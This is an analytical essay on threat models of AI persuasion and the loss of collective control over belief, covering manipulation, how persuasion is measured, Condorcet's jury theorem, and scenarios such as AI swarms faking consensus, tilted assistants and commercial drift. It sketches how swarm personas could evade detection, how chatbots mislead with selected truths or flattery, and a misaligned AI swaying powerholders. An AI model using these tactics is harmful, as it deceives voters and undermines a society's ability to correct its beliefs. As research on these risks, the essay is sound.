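# Threat models of AI persuasion and the loss of collective control over belief

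## Persuasion, manipulation and threat models: the background

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can argue with one person at length and answer their objections, and its copies can do the same with many people at once. Some researchers, companies and governments fear that this ability could leave a society unable to steer or correct what it believes.

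*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in Massachusetts on Question 4, a state ballot question on legalising and regulating psychedelic substances. About 500 people received an explanation of the question, rated their position from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes), wrote a few sentences about their reasons, and then talked with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for a yes vote with some participants and for a no vote with others, while a control group talked with a chatbot that did neither. Among people who began strongly opposed (below 20), those who heard the case for yes ended about 15 points higher than the control group. Among strong supporters, the case for no lowered support by about 6 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of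 political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, although points on an opinion scale and percentage points of votes are different units.

A shift of this kind in a few dozen volunteers does not by itself endanger a society. To do so, the effect would have to stay large when no researcher pays people to sit through the conversation. Vargiu and Nai note that people outside experiments meet many competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike. The chatbots would also have to push mostly one way, since *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) observes that messages produced for both sides might cancel out. Enough voters would have to encounter the chatbots and keep their new opinions until polling day, and journalists, opponents and the voters themselves would have to fail to answer the campaign. Finally, the changes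 of opinion would have to add up to a loss of collective epistemic control, which is a society's ability to form its beliefs through processes it can inspect, contest and correct. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) suggests that the main risk may lie less in the force of any one message than in the scale, speed and coordination with which people can deploy AI-generated content.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

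From here on, "persuasion" refers to communication intended to change what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, also uses the word broadly, to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses it more narrowly, for attempts to influence people by offering reasons they can evaluate.

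Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues set three conditions for manipulation by an AI system. The system's output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. None of these conditions requires the system to have intentions, so they can be applied even though researchers disagree about whether language models have any. A chatbot's arguments can still be "meant" to persuade in the sense that someone instructed it to persuade, or rewarded it in training for doing so.

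The neighbouring terms are easiest to tell apart with one chatbot and one ballot question.

| Term | How the influence works | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant evidence and reasons that the person can weigh | The chatbot explains what Question 4 would legalise and describes clinical trials along with their limits |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning | It hints that the voter's friends would think less of anyone who voted no |
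| Deception | Manipulates by causing a false belief | It invents an endorsement from the state's doctors |
| Coercion | Leaves the person only one reasonable option | It threatens to publish the voter's private messages |
| Nudging | Changes how a choice is laid out and removes no option | It always lists the arguments for yes first |

Nudging overlaps with other forms of influence. Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people reflect. But they find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts healthier food at eye level, because the arrangement influences them without their awareness.

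Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The trickery account covers Iago's lies to Othello but not nagging or emotional blackmail, which need not trick anyone. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Guilt trips and peer pressure are difficult for this definition because the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who guilts someone openly has tried to manipulate them but failed to hide it.

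The dispute affects how well disclosure can prevent manipulation by chatbots. If manipulation must be hidden, telling users exactly how a chatbot is trying to sway them removes most of the problem. But if pressure is enough to count as manipulation, a chatbot that openly shames its users still manipulates them. El-Sayed and colleagues base their conditions on damage to decision-making, so the conditions can cover both open and hidden manipulation.

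### Two border cases

Suppose the chatbot tells a voter only true things about Question 4, all of them in favour, and leaves out every known risk. The behavioural scientist Todd Rogers calls deliberately misleading someone with true statements "paltering". In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers distinguishes it from merely failing to volunteer information, because the palterer intends to distort the other person's view. Rogers told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that people who discover the tactic react as if the speaker had lied to them.

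Leaving things out is not always paltering, though. A campaign volunteer wearing a badge does it too, but the badge lets the listener allow for the volunteer's bias. A supposedly neutral adviser who makes the same selection takes away the listener's reason to look for the other side. Jones and Bergen think there may be no clear boundary between rational and manipulative persuasion here, and experiments can fall in the unclear area. In their study of the US presidential election, Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental while instructing it to argue for one candidate, and revealed the instruction only afterwards. A one-sided argument from an AI described as neutral is closer to manipulation than the same argument made under a party's name.

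Now suppose the chatbot argues for a no vote and tells the voter about a real person who suffered lasting harm after taking a psychedelic drug. Frightening someone with the truth is not manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does, which seem acceptable even when they teach the viewer nothing new. By one test, which several philosophers have proposed in different forms, a speaker is manipulative if they try to produce more fear than the danger warrants or fix the listener's attention on something that matters little to the choice. The story helps the voter to judge if the harm is common, but if the harm is extremely rare and the chatbot picked the story because the voter had mentioned panic attacks, the chatbot is exploiting a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly think that personalisation does little harm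 in itself but can make fearmongering more effective against an anxious person.

Where researchers draw this line affects the figures they report. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's manipulation trials, which count appeals to fear as one of eight manipulative cues.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues divide the harms of persuasion into process harm, which is damage to a person's reasoning, and outcome harm, which results from the new belief or action. Either can occur without the other. If a chatbot used sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person went on to develop an eating disorder, there would be outcome harm without process harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the opposite case, in which a woman who has decided to leave an abusive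 partner begins to waver, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. She ends up better off, but it would still have been preferable for the friend to find an honest way to help her.

Many philosophers would call the friend's act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against it even though the benefit outweighs that. But the philosopher Shlomo Cohen holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people use small manipulations all the time to calm insecurities and ease awkward encounters. On that view, the presence of a manipulative tactic is weak evidence of harm.

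The choice between the two kinds of harm also affects law and testing. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for a developer testing a model before release, who can observe what the model does but not what later happens to its users. Researchers also may not cause serious harm in an experiment to measure it. Harm to a society can go undetected too. A campaign that frightened citizens into a correct belief would look harmless in a survey of what they know, but it would leave them no better able to resist the next campaign, which might be false.

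### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, to whom, by which steps and under which conditions. Jones and Bergen give the reason for writing one: evaluations can track real risks only if researchers first say in which specific ways the harm might come about. For AI persuasion the account needs six parts, filled in here for an imagined campaign on Question 4:

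- actor: an advocacy group that wants the measure to pass
- system: a language model with instructions to argue for yes
- audience: Massachusetts voters who have not made up their minds
- channel: a chat window on a website that presents itself as a neutral voter guide
- mechanism: true claims, chosen so that voters never hear of the risks
- harm: the measure passes on the votes of people who misunderstand it and cannot find out why they came to support it

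The actor need not be a person with bad intentions. Researchers call it misuse when someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment when the system causes harm that its user did not intend, for instance because training taught it to produce plausible statements instead of true ones. In a misalignment version of the Question 4 case, an ordinary assistant gives slanted answers to everyone who asks about the measure. No advocacy group is involved, and the developer may not know.

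A forecast, by contrast, gives the probability of an event by some date. "There is a 5% chance that chatbots will decide a state referendum by 2030" is a forecast, but it leaves open how they would do so. A worst-case story describes the disaster but need not show that each step towards it is possible. A threat model commits its author to specific steps, which critics can challenge one at a time. If the only people who open the chat window already intend to vote yes, the threat model above fails because the system reaches no one whose vote it needs to change, however persuasive it is.

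### How researchers measure persuasion

To measure how much a message changes people's opinions, researchers usually run a randomised experiment. They ask participants for their opinion, randomly assign them either to talk with the persuasive AI (the treatment group) or not (the control group), and then ask again. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the treatment. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The effect is the treatment group's average rating afterwards minus the control group's.

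The measured effect of AI persuasion depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the comparison removes any effect of simply talking to a machine. Akbulut and colleagues' control group read information cards that already favoured one side, so their results show only what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Lin and colleagues had no neutral control group for people with moderate views on Question 4. They compared those who heard the case for yes with those who heard the case for no, and found a gap of about 23 points, which is the sum of two effects in opposite directions.

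The 15-point effect among strong opponents of Question 4 is also imprecise because it was estimated from 99 people. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 6 to 24 points.

Studies report their results in several units, and an invented example shows how these relate. A chatbot tries to persuade 100 people to support a new bus lane and chats with 100 others about cooking. Afterwards, the cooking group averages 46 on the 0–100 scale and the bus-lane group averages 54. The standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions spread around the average, is 32 points in both groups. Forty-five people in the cooking group and 55 in the bus-lane group are above 50, and nobody is exactly at 50.

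| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the scale | 54 − 46 | 8 points |
| Shift in standard deviations | 8 ÷ 32 | 0.25 |
| Rise in the share in favour | 55% − 45% | 10 percentage points |
| Share of opponents who switch, if no supporter does | 10 ÷ 55 | about 18% |
| Odds ratio | (55 ÷ 45) ÷ (45 ÷ 55) | about 1.5 |

The conversion into standard deviations depends on how divided people are. A standard deviation of 32 points is realistic for a partisan question. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian election experiment, participants who began one standard deviation apart in their preference between the two main candidates ended about 33 points apart. If opinions varied half as much, the same 8 points would be half a standard deviation, and the effect would look twice as large.

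The average shift in points does not determine how many people switched sides. If all 100 people move up by 8 points, the average shift is 8, but only those who began just below 50 cross the middle. The average is also 8 if 90 people do not move and 10 move from 10 to 90, so all 10 cross. Counting switches can also mislead, because the count includes someone who moves from 49 to 51 but not someone who moves from 0 to 49.

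"Percentage points" can mean different things in different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues use the term for points of agreement on the scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the signing of a real petition, meaning that over ten more people in every hundred signed. Relative figures also need to be read alongside absolute ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot told to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible, which in absolute terms was a shift of 10.6 points against 8.3. Shifts in opinion also do not convert into action at a fixed rate. Effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated across the conditions tested in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

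## What collective control over belief means

Collective epistemic control is a society's ability to inspect, contest and correct the processes that form its beliefs. If a chatbot shifted opinion on a ballot question, the society would need this control to notice the shift, argue about it and reverse it if it was a mistake. An experiment that found an 8-point shift in opinion would not, by that finding alone, establish whether the society could do so.

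Collective control over belief means that people can check, dispute and revise what their society believes. Nobody is in charge of what a country believes about smoking, for example, but researchers can look up the studies behind the belief, a dissenting doctor can publish against it, and health agencies can change their advice. This kind of control doesn't guarantee that a society's beliefs are true, and a society without it can still be right by chance.

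### Four conditions

Collective control over belief is possible when a society has several independent sources of information, no small group holds most of the influence, people can openly challenge what others believe, and institutions detect and correct errors. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly want knowledge systems that run on AI to be transparent, accountable, open to revision and decentralised.

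It is harder to judge whether sources are independent than to count them. Ten websites that rewrite the same press release amount to one source. Marchal and colleagues at Google warn that AI agents could create a false consensus by producing material that seems to come from many unrelated authors. Even honest AI systems may repeat one another's mistakes if developers train them on overlapping data. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in twenty million questions. In the simulation, a correlation of 0.2 raises this to about once in 2,000 questions, and a correlation of 0.5 to about once in 66. In those cases, someone who consulted all 14 would see perfect agreement and have no reason to doubt it.

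Independent sources do not help much if hardly anyone uses them. A country can have thousands of newspapers, blogs and research groups while its people still get most of their beliefs from two companies, so that an error by either company spreads across the country.

The history of stomach ulcers illustrates the need for open challenge. Doctors long believed that stomach acid was the main cause, and some were sure enough to support fining anyone who advocated the rival bacterial theory, which turned out to be correct. The philosopher Neil Levy recounts the episode in *Bad Beliefs* (2022), but does not conclude that scientists should abandon a theory whenever they meet contrary evidence, because there is always plenty of it. A profession can stubbornly resist a correct theory and still come to accept it, provided it does not silence the theory's advocates.

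Freedom to object achieves little if nobody has to respond. Courts, scientific journals, statistical offices and newsrooms can turn an objection into a ruling, a retraction or a revised figure. Levy holds that a scientific consensus is reliable only after all the relevant disciplines have stress-tested it over a long period. By that standard, the public had good reason to defer to climate science but not to the early science of COVID-19.

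### Problems that can occur without a loss of control

Misinformation is a fault in content. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development, distinguishes the quality of content from the stability of the system through which a society comes to know things. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that Question 4, the Massachusetts measure on psychedelics, would let supermarkets sell the drugs. If a rival paper checks the text of the measure and the first paper prints a correction, the system has worked even though false content circulated.

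Polarisation need not destroy collective control over belief. Two halves of a country can disagree bitterly about abortion while accepting the same election count and taking their disputes to the same courts. That control is in danger when the two sides are so divided that neither accepts any source that could prove it wrong.

Low trust is ambiguous evidence of lost control, because people who stop believing a ministry that has lied to them are exercising control. But distrust can spread to sources that deserve trust. Levy argues that people trust genuine experts less because they know that frauds imitate the signs of expertise.

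Deceiving an individual is a smaller threat to collective control over belief. If a fraudster talks a pensioner out of their savings, the pensioner is seriously harmed, but the bank and the police can establish what happened and warn others.

A society could also lose control without any of these problems, for example if everyone believed the same true things and trusted the same honest broadcaster, but nobody knew how to check its reports anymore.

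### How philosophers and policy researchers describe the danger

The policy literature mostly uses the term "epistemic security". *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2020), published through the Alan Turing Institute, calls a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. The threats include hostile actors, "blunderers" who do damage by accident, an abundance of information that spreads attention thin, insular communities, and technologies that make it harder to tell which sources deserve trust. Seger's group studied hypothetical crises in workshops and concluded that governments should not tackle these threats one by one, because a remedy for one can worsen another. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger,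 2026) defines the term more simply as a society's collective ability to produce and use trustworthy information.

Epistemic security and collective epistemic control overlap but are not identical. If a single institution kept a society well informed, that society might count as secure under these definitions. It would have control only if people outside the institution could examine its work and overrule it.

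"Epistemic erosion" is the gradual loss of epistemic security. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that no single use of AI undermines shared knowledge but that many uses together might. A newspaper short of money has AI write its articles, a platform adopts filters that happen to reward content for looking trustworthy, and a research institute speeds up its papers with AI and lets some invented citations through. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it. Meanwhile, AI produces plausible material faster than people can verify it, until many people give up trying to tell what is true, which Grey and Segerie call "epistemic learned helplessness".

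This account rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles, but this does not measure whether readers or editors have become worse at catching errors. The erosion account also assumes that verification stays slow while production speeds up. AI can help with checking too, and Marchal and colleagues describe systems that could verify claims at scale.

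*Bad Beliefs* (Levy, 2022) focuses on the environment in which people reason rather than on their reasoning. Levy compares someone with a badly mistaken belief to a tourist who reads a map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it. On Levy's view, most people who reject climate science or vaccines are responding sensibly to sources they have reason to trust, in an environment that others have polluted. If Levy is right, teaching critical thinking will help less than making it hard for non-experts to pass as experts. It would also mean that an AI campaign could mislead a society without exploiting any weakness in anyone's reasoning, so tests that look only for manipulative tactics would miss it.

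McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, reaches a worrying conclusion from modest premises. McKenna thinks AI is roughly as persuasive as people and doubts that it will ever be far more persuasive, since people are generally wary of attempts to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has since challenged the first premise, but McKenna's argument does not depend on it. McKenna also limits the argument to companies that use AI to offer genuine arguments for conclusions they accept.

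The argument then depends on what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Nobody can think of every argument on every issue, so people rely on universities, think tanks, the media and one another to supply them. They reason well only if this supply roughly represents the good arguments on each side. Producing arguments used to take time and labour. AI removes that limit, so whoever runs it can outproduce everyone else. But only a handful of companies can afford to build a leading model, so those companies could decide which arguments people come across. This imbalance would be a problem even if the companies meant well.

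The weak point in McKenna's case is the step from building models to dominating debate. Campaigners on every side can pay to use the same model, and they choose their own conclusions. The company that sells access still decides how to train the model and which arguments it will refuse to produce, and those decisions affect all its customers at once. Producing an argument is also much easier than getting anyone to read it. McKenna's case is stronger for chatbots that millions of people already consult, because the company then supplies both the argument and the audience.

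### A worked example: the jury theorem

The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, partly explains why concentrated influence matters even if the influential source is good. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters decide independently and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

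If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, there is a 97.9% chance that at least 51 of them, a majority, are right. The majority is more reliable than any one voter because 51 people rarely make the same mistake together.

Now suppose 30 of the voters copy one source that is right 80% of the time, while the other 71 still decide for themselves.

- When the source is right, it delivers 30 correct votes. Only 21 of the other 71 voters need to be right, which is practically certain.
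- When the source is wrong, 51 of the other 71 need to be right. On average only about 43 are, and the chance of reaching 51 is 2.6%.

The majority is therefore right in 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 2.6% of cases, or about 80.5%. Each copier's accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, and the average accuracy of all 101 voters has risen from 60% to about 66%, so a survey that tested voters one at a time would show an improvement. But the majority's accuracy has fallen from 98% to 81%, hardly better than the source alone.

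The same calculation for other arrangements shows how much depends on concentration. Every source in the table is right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement of the 101 voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All decide independently | 98% |
| 10 copy one source | 96% |
| 30 copy one source | 81% |
| 30 copy three independent sources, 10 voters each | 96% |

Adding voters does not repair the damage. In a very large electorate, if a share *s* of voters follows a source that is wrong, the correct answer gets 60% of the remaining votes, or 0.6 × (1 − *s*) of the total. That is a majority only if *s* is below one in six. Above that level, the majority is wrong nearly every time the source is. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a more general threshold. If independent voters favour the correct answer over any other by a margin Δ (here 60% − 40%, or 0.2), each voter's chance of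 following the source must stay below Δ ÷ (1 + Δ), which is again one in six.

Such dependence can be hard to see. Karge shows that when the source is only as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability that a voter follows the source, which is just 0.03 at the threshold. But dependence does not always ruin a group's judgement. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews models in which large groups stay accurate even though their members influence one another, as long as that influence is diffuse enough.

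The example makes strong assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* identifies the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main one, but many political questions depend partly on values. The example also assumes that the 30 voters copy blindly. Levy cites evidence that almost nobody does this, since even young children reject implausible claims from a parent. Finally, it assumes that voters start out better than chance. If each were right only 45% of the time, an independent majority would be right in about 16% of cases, and having 30 of them copy the same source would raise that to about 80%. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue against concentrated influence therefore has to show that the public would have judged reasonably well without it.

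### Hard cases

**One source persuades everyone of truths.** If the source never erred, copying it would make the majority right every time, so the jury calculation would show no problem. But the society has no way to notice if the source starts making mistakes or changes hands, so it has lost control even though its beliefs are true. Agreement alone does not cause this loss of control. Nearly everyone believes that the Earth is round, but sailors, astronomers and satellite engineers can each confirm it in their own way.

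McKenna discusses a related worry from John Stuart Mill, who feared that people would repeat true ideas as "dead dogmas" without knowing the reasons for them. One person can safely rely on others to know those reasons, but something has gone badly wrong if nobody in the society knows them.

**A society knowingly defers to a reliable AI.** People already defer to doctors and engineers, and Levy regards most deference as rational. A society that chose to rely on an AI system for economic forecasts, for example, would keep its control as long as it could check a sample of the forecasts by other methods and reverse the decision. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes between getting a belief from a reliable source and understanding the reasons for it, and argues that reliable AI removes the incentive to understand. After a generation, the society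 might still have the legal right to overrule the system but no economists who could tell when to use it.

McKenna is undecided about predictions of this sort, because it is unclear why people would stop arguing and investigating just because a machine can do it for them. The definition does not settle that dispute, but it implies that the thing to monitor is whether people outside the system can still find its errors.

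McKenna imagines health officials using persuasive AI to promote a new vaccine that regulators have approved and that needs uptake above 95%. A successful campaign would shift many people's beliefs in the same direction, but this would not be a loss of collective control if independent researchers could examine the trial data, critics could publish, and officials would withdraw the vaccine if serious side effects emerged. A campaign that hid reports of side effects would weaken collective control even if the vaccine were safe.

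McKenna doubts that rules for such campaigns can stay out of politics, because people who distrust the vaccine will also dispute whether the campaign is honest. Asking about the process reduces this problem but does not remove it. Opponents may agree that the trial data should be public and still disagree about whether the officials have published all of it.

**Propaganda succeeds without AI.** From the 1950s, the American tobacco industry responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by spreading doubt about the science. "Doubt is our product", read a 1969 industry memo. Levy, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, explains that the industry tried to leave the public unsure whom to believe rather than to prove a rival theory. It did this in part by imitating the marks of real expertise, and others later used the same methods against climate science. The tobacco campaign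 attacked collective epistemic control and delayed correction for decades. Since control can be lost without AI, a threat model that attributes this loss to AI has to identify AI's uplift, meaning the harm it adds beyond what such a campaign could do without it.

### Did societies ever have it?

A critic could object, citing the tobacco case, that societies never had much control over belief to lose. Churches, governments and a few broadcasters have dominated public belief for long periods, and most citizens have never been able to check most of what they believe. If no society has met the four conditions, people who warn that AI will take control away seem to be comparing the future with a past that never existed.

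The usual reply is that control comes in degrees. A country with three competing broadcasters and independent courts has more of it than a country with one state channel, though neither fully meets the conditions. Higgins and Martin (2026), in *Verification, Deliberation, Accountability*, sort democracies into those that function, those that are hollowing out and those that only simulate democracy. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), adds that the amount a society needs can change. Seger is concerned that societies need more epistemic security to deal with the crises they now face, without claiming that it is in an especially dire state or that the threats to it will get much worse. For example, a public that takes five years to recognise a mistake may cope with a slow problem but fail in a pandemic.

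Accepting this reply means giving up the picture of a society that loses all control overnight. Anyone who predicts a loss must now estimate its size and how much control the society had to begin with, and both are hard to estimate. Levy (2023) argues in *It's our epistemic environment, not our attitude toward truth, that matters* that fewer people believe clearly false things than surveys and social media suggest, so any decline may be smaller than people commonly think.

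Marchal and colleagues call measuring collective epistemic health an open problem. One test they propose is to simulate a social network of AI agents, have someone try to delete the evidence of a historical event, and observe how the others discover and repair the deletion.

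## The main threat models and the premises they share

Threat models of AI persuasion differ mainly in who or what does the persuading. In the best-known version, a government or political party spreads AI-written propaganda. The persuader might also be the company that runs a popular chatbot, many rival movements, or a product not designed to persuade. A defence against one of these may do nothing against another. For example, removing fake accounts would not stop a company from slanting its own assistant.

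| Threat model | Actor | System | Audience | Mechanism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside campaign | A government, party or hired contractor | A fleet of AI personas | Members of online communities | Fakes a consensus | People misjudge what others think and lose trust in public debate |
| 2. Tilted assistant | The assistant's owner, or a government with power over the owner | A widely used assistant | Its users | Slants or withholds answers | One party shapes a population's beliefs and few people can tell |
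| 3. Persuasion race | Many movements, parties and states | Chatbots, tutors, companions and targeting tools | Followers and possible converts | Each group spreads its ideas and shields its members from rivals | Society splinters, or one ideology entrenches itself |
| 4. Commercial drift | Companies that intend no harm | Assistants and companions built to please | Customers | Flattery and dependence | Beliefs drift away from the evidence |
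| 5. Misaligned AI | An AI system with goals its developers did not intend | The same system | People who hold power | Influences their decisions | Humans lose control of AI |

### Outside campaigns

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying their tone and content, and adapt as people respond. The agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

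In a campaign on Question 4, one agent might pose as a nurse in a parents' group and another as a veteran on a hunting forum. Both would chat normally for weeks before mentioning the ballot. If a story about a traumatised soldier drew sympathetic replies on the forum, agents elsewhere could try their own versions within minutes, and others could "like" whichever version did best. A parent who watched the nurse and a dozen strangers decide to vote yes might conclude that most people had decided the same.

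Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus. They hold that citizens adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so no single message has to be very persuasive. Platforms catch older networks of automated accounts largely because the accounts behave alike, so agents that write in different styles and post at different hours would be harder to spot.

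A swarm could also do damage without changing anyone's mind about the issue. It could harass a journalist until they left public life, or fill the web with pages that developers later use to train other AI systems. Some operators might welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to distrust the real ones. At the extreme, Schroeder and colleagues suggest, a swarm that spreads doubt about courts and electoral commissions could make the public willing to accept a postponed election.

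They present all of these as conditional claims, most likely to come true where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. People may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. Past campaigns also give reason for doubt. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive and that AI removes those limits, but an AI campaign would still have to reach more than a small share of users.

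Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, that by October 2026 there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply judgement and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation. They also note that only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so most of the population would not encounter a swarm directly. But those who are online include many journalists, politicians and religious leaders, who could pass on a false consensus by radio or word of mouth. Listeners would have no way to see that it began with suspicious accounts, and an online fact-check might never reach them.

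Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. The large effects many predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear, and traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. These findings are good evidence against the claim that AI propaganda was already deciding elections, but weaker evidence about slower harms. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks AI is more likely to steadily erode trust in institutions than to swing an election.

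### A tilted assistant

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, uses the term "epistemic centralization" for the change from using a search engine to asking an assistant. A search engine gives people a list of sources that may disagree and that they have to compare, whereas an assistant usually gives them one finished answer.

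Every statement in a tilted answer could be true, as in the example of paltering about Question 4. A voter would not see the sources that the assistant left out, or know whether it gave other voters the same answer.

An owner can produce such a tilt, for example, by giving the model written instructions or filtering its output. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that a developer can also choose training data that favours an opinion, and cites the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A government can get the same result without building anything if it can threaten the owner's licence, contracts or staff. It can also pressure the owners of every assistant in the country at once, so that users can't avoid the tilt by switching to a rival.

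The owner might instead favour one side by giving it better tools. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes the worry that access to the most capable AI could decide contests of persuasion, letting a campaign with a weak case beat a rival with a strong one. Owners largely control that access, unless anyone can download an equally capable model.

Influence of this sort is not yet a loss of collective control over belief. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the available correction mechanisms fail. For a tilted assistant, those mechanisms include rival assistants, employees who leak, and researchers who compare several assistants' answers to the same questions. A crude tilt would probably not last long in a country with a free press.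 This threat model is more plausible where the tilt is slight, where the assistant adapts its answers to each user so that outsiders cannot easily reproduce them, or where a government can silence anyone who discovers the tilt.

### A persuasion race

Rival persuaders could damage a society even if none of them won. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) starts from the observation that ideologies already compete for followers. Those that urge followers to recruit others and hold on to their children tend to grow. They grow more slowly because people pass ideas on imperfectly, so children often believe something different from their parents, and because false ideas run into contrary evidence.

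AI could weaken both limits. A tutor or companion loyal to an ideology could repeat its teachings for years, answer each doubt, and explain away inconvenient facts. Even a modest gain in fidelity would compound over generations. If 70% of children kept their parents' ideology in each generation and nobody else joined, about 34% of the great-grandchildren would still hold it (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If AI tutors raised the rate to 95%, the figure would be about 86%. This calculation is the same whether or not the ideology is true, and Barnes expects highly effective persuasion to make truth matter less to an idea's success.

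Fear would then drive groups further apart. Parents who believed a rival group's AI could convert their children would have reason to let them see only approved content. In Barnes's extreme scenarios, society either splits into isolated ideological groups that cannot cooperate or falls under stable authoritarian rule. Either outcome would make it harder for people to discover that they were wrong about something important.

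The race could begin without astonishing chatbots, if a government used AI to make censorship much cheaper and its existing propaganda somewhat more effective. It also depends on who has the tools. If every side had equally good ones, the balance between ideologies might stay where it is, or shift towards whichever side had the better arguments. But large movements have more money and more data about their followers, so equal access is not guaranteed.

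Barnes also gives reasons to discount the scenario. Barnes thinks that most past fears of epistemic decline were wrong, and that many absurd beliefs serve more to show group membership than to guide action. An AI system that changed what people profess might therefore have little effect on what they do.

### Commercial drift

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA, a language model he had been asked to check for discriminatory language, was sentient. Google did not want to persuade anyone of this. Burtell and Woodside (2023) use the case in *Artificial Influence* to show that an AI system can change a person's beliefs without anyone intending it, so their definition of AI persuasion does not require intent.

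The argument rests on commercial incentives. A company loses customers if its chatbot states obvious falsehoods, but it may lose none if the falsehoods are plausible and users never catch them. Companies also profit when people keep talking to their chatbots. The designers of Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation. Their in-house study reported 23 turns per session, compared with nine in text conversations between people.

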